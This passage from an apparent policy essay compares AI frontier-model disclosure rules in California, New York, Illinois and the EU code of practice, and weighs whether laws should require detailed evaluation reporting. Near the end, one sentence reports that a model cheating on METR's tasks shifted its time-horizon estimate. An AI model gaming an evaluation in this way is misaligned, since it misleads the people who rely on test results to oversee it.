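The EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose directly to regulators information similar to what California makes them publish, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Companies can choose to show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign the code's safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial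 information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from January 2028 | Published in 2025; voluntary |
| Regulator gets | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports | The same, plus details of ownership | Redacted audit report; incident reports | Detailed report on each model |
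| Public gets | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | The same, plus the redacted audit report | A summary, where needed |
| Is a summary of test results enough? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the public |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, security, public safety, other laws | The same | Redactions allowed in the audit report | Commercial secrets, safeguards |
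| Must companies publish code or raw data? | No | No | Not among the duties LegiScan lists | No |
| Is peer review required? | No | No | No; a compliance audit instead | No |

These laws may already be affecting what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.

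### Should the law require more detail?

One argument for requiring companies to publish details is that readers could then compare results. All three cards that Reed and colleagues scored included a version of the same virology test. Google gave error bars but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no error bars. A reader needs both to tell whether a model beats the experts. If every company had to report both, none would look worse than its rivals just because it had disclosed more.

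McCaslin and colleagues also point to industries that misled the public about safety. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Their Volkswagen example gives weaker support for more detailed forms, because Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests that were already compulsory. Catching that kind of deception takes independent testing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient".

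Cost is a fairly weak objection to the criteria McCaslin and colleagues propose, since many of their sample answers took only a few sentences. Some of the work those answers describe is expensive, though. In their invented example of a human baseline, 15 experts each work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. A developer can avoid that expense and still get credit by explaining why it made no human comparison.

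STREAM proposes that an independent body vouch for details that have to stay secret. If a law required this for every model, somebody would have to pay for enough qualified reviewers and give them time to do the work before release.

A more serious danger is that companies will test less. California and New York require summaries of the assessments conducted under a company's own framework, so a company with a less demanding framework has less to report. It can't drop a test in secret, because it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. Under STREAM, which grades each reported test separately, a developer could also raise its average by leaving out poorly documented tests. To prevent this, a law would have to specify which dangers companies must test for, as well as what they must report.

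Companies may also write their reports to satisfy the form rather than to inform readers. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming and limit innovation. STREAM tries to reduce this risk by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But specific questions go out of date. If a legislature had copied STREAM into law in 2025, companies would have had to describe their human graders in detail but not say whether the model had cheated. Accounting for cheating changed METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 by about seven hours.

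It therefore seems sensible for the law to require only a short list of facts and leave the rest to standards that experts can update. The list could include the exact model version, the number of tasks or participants, the number of attempts, the error bars, and whether anyone checked the grader. These facts will matter for almost any future test, and a company that has run the test properly already knows them.
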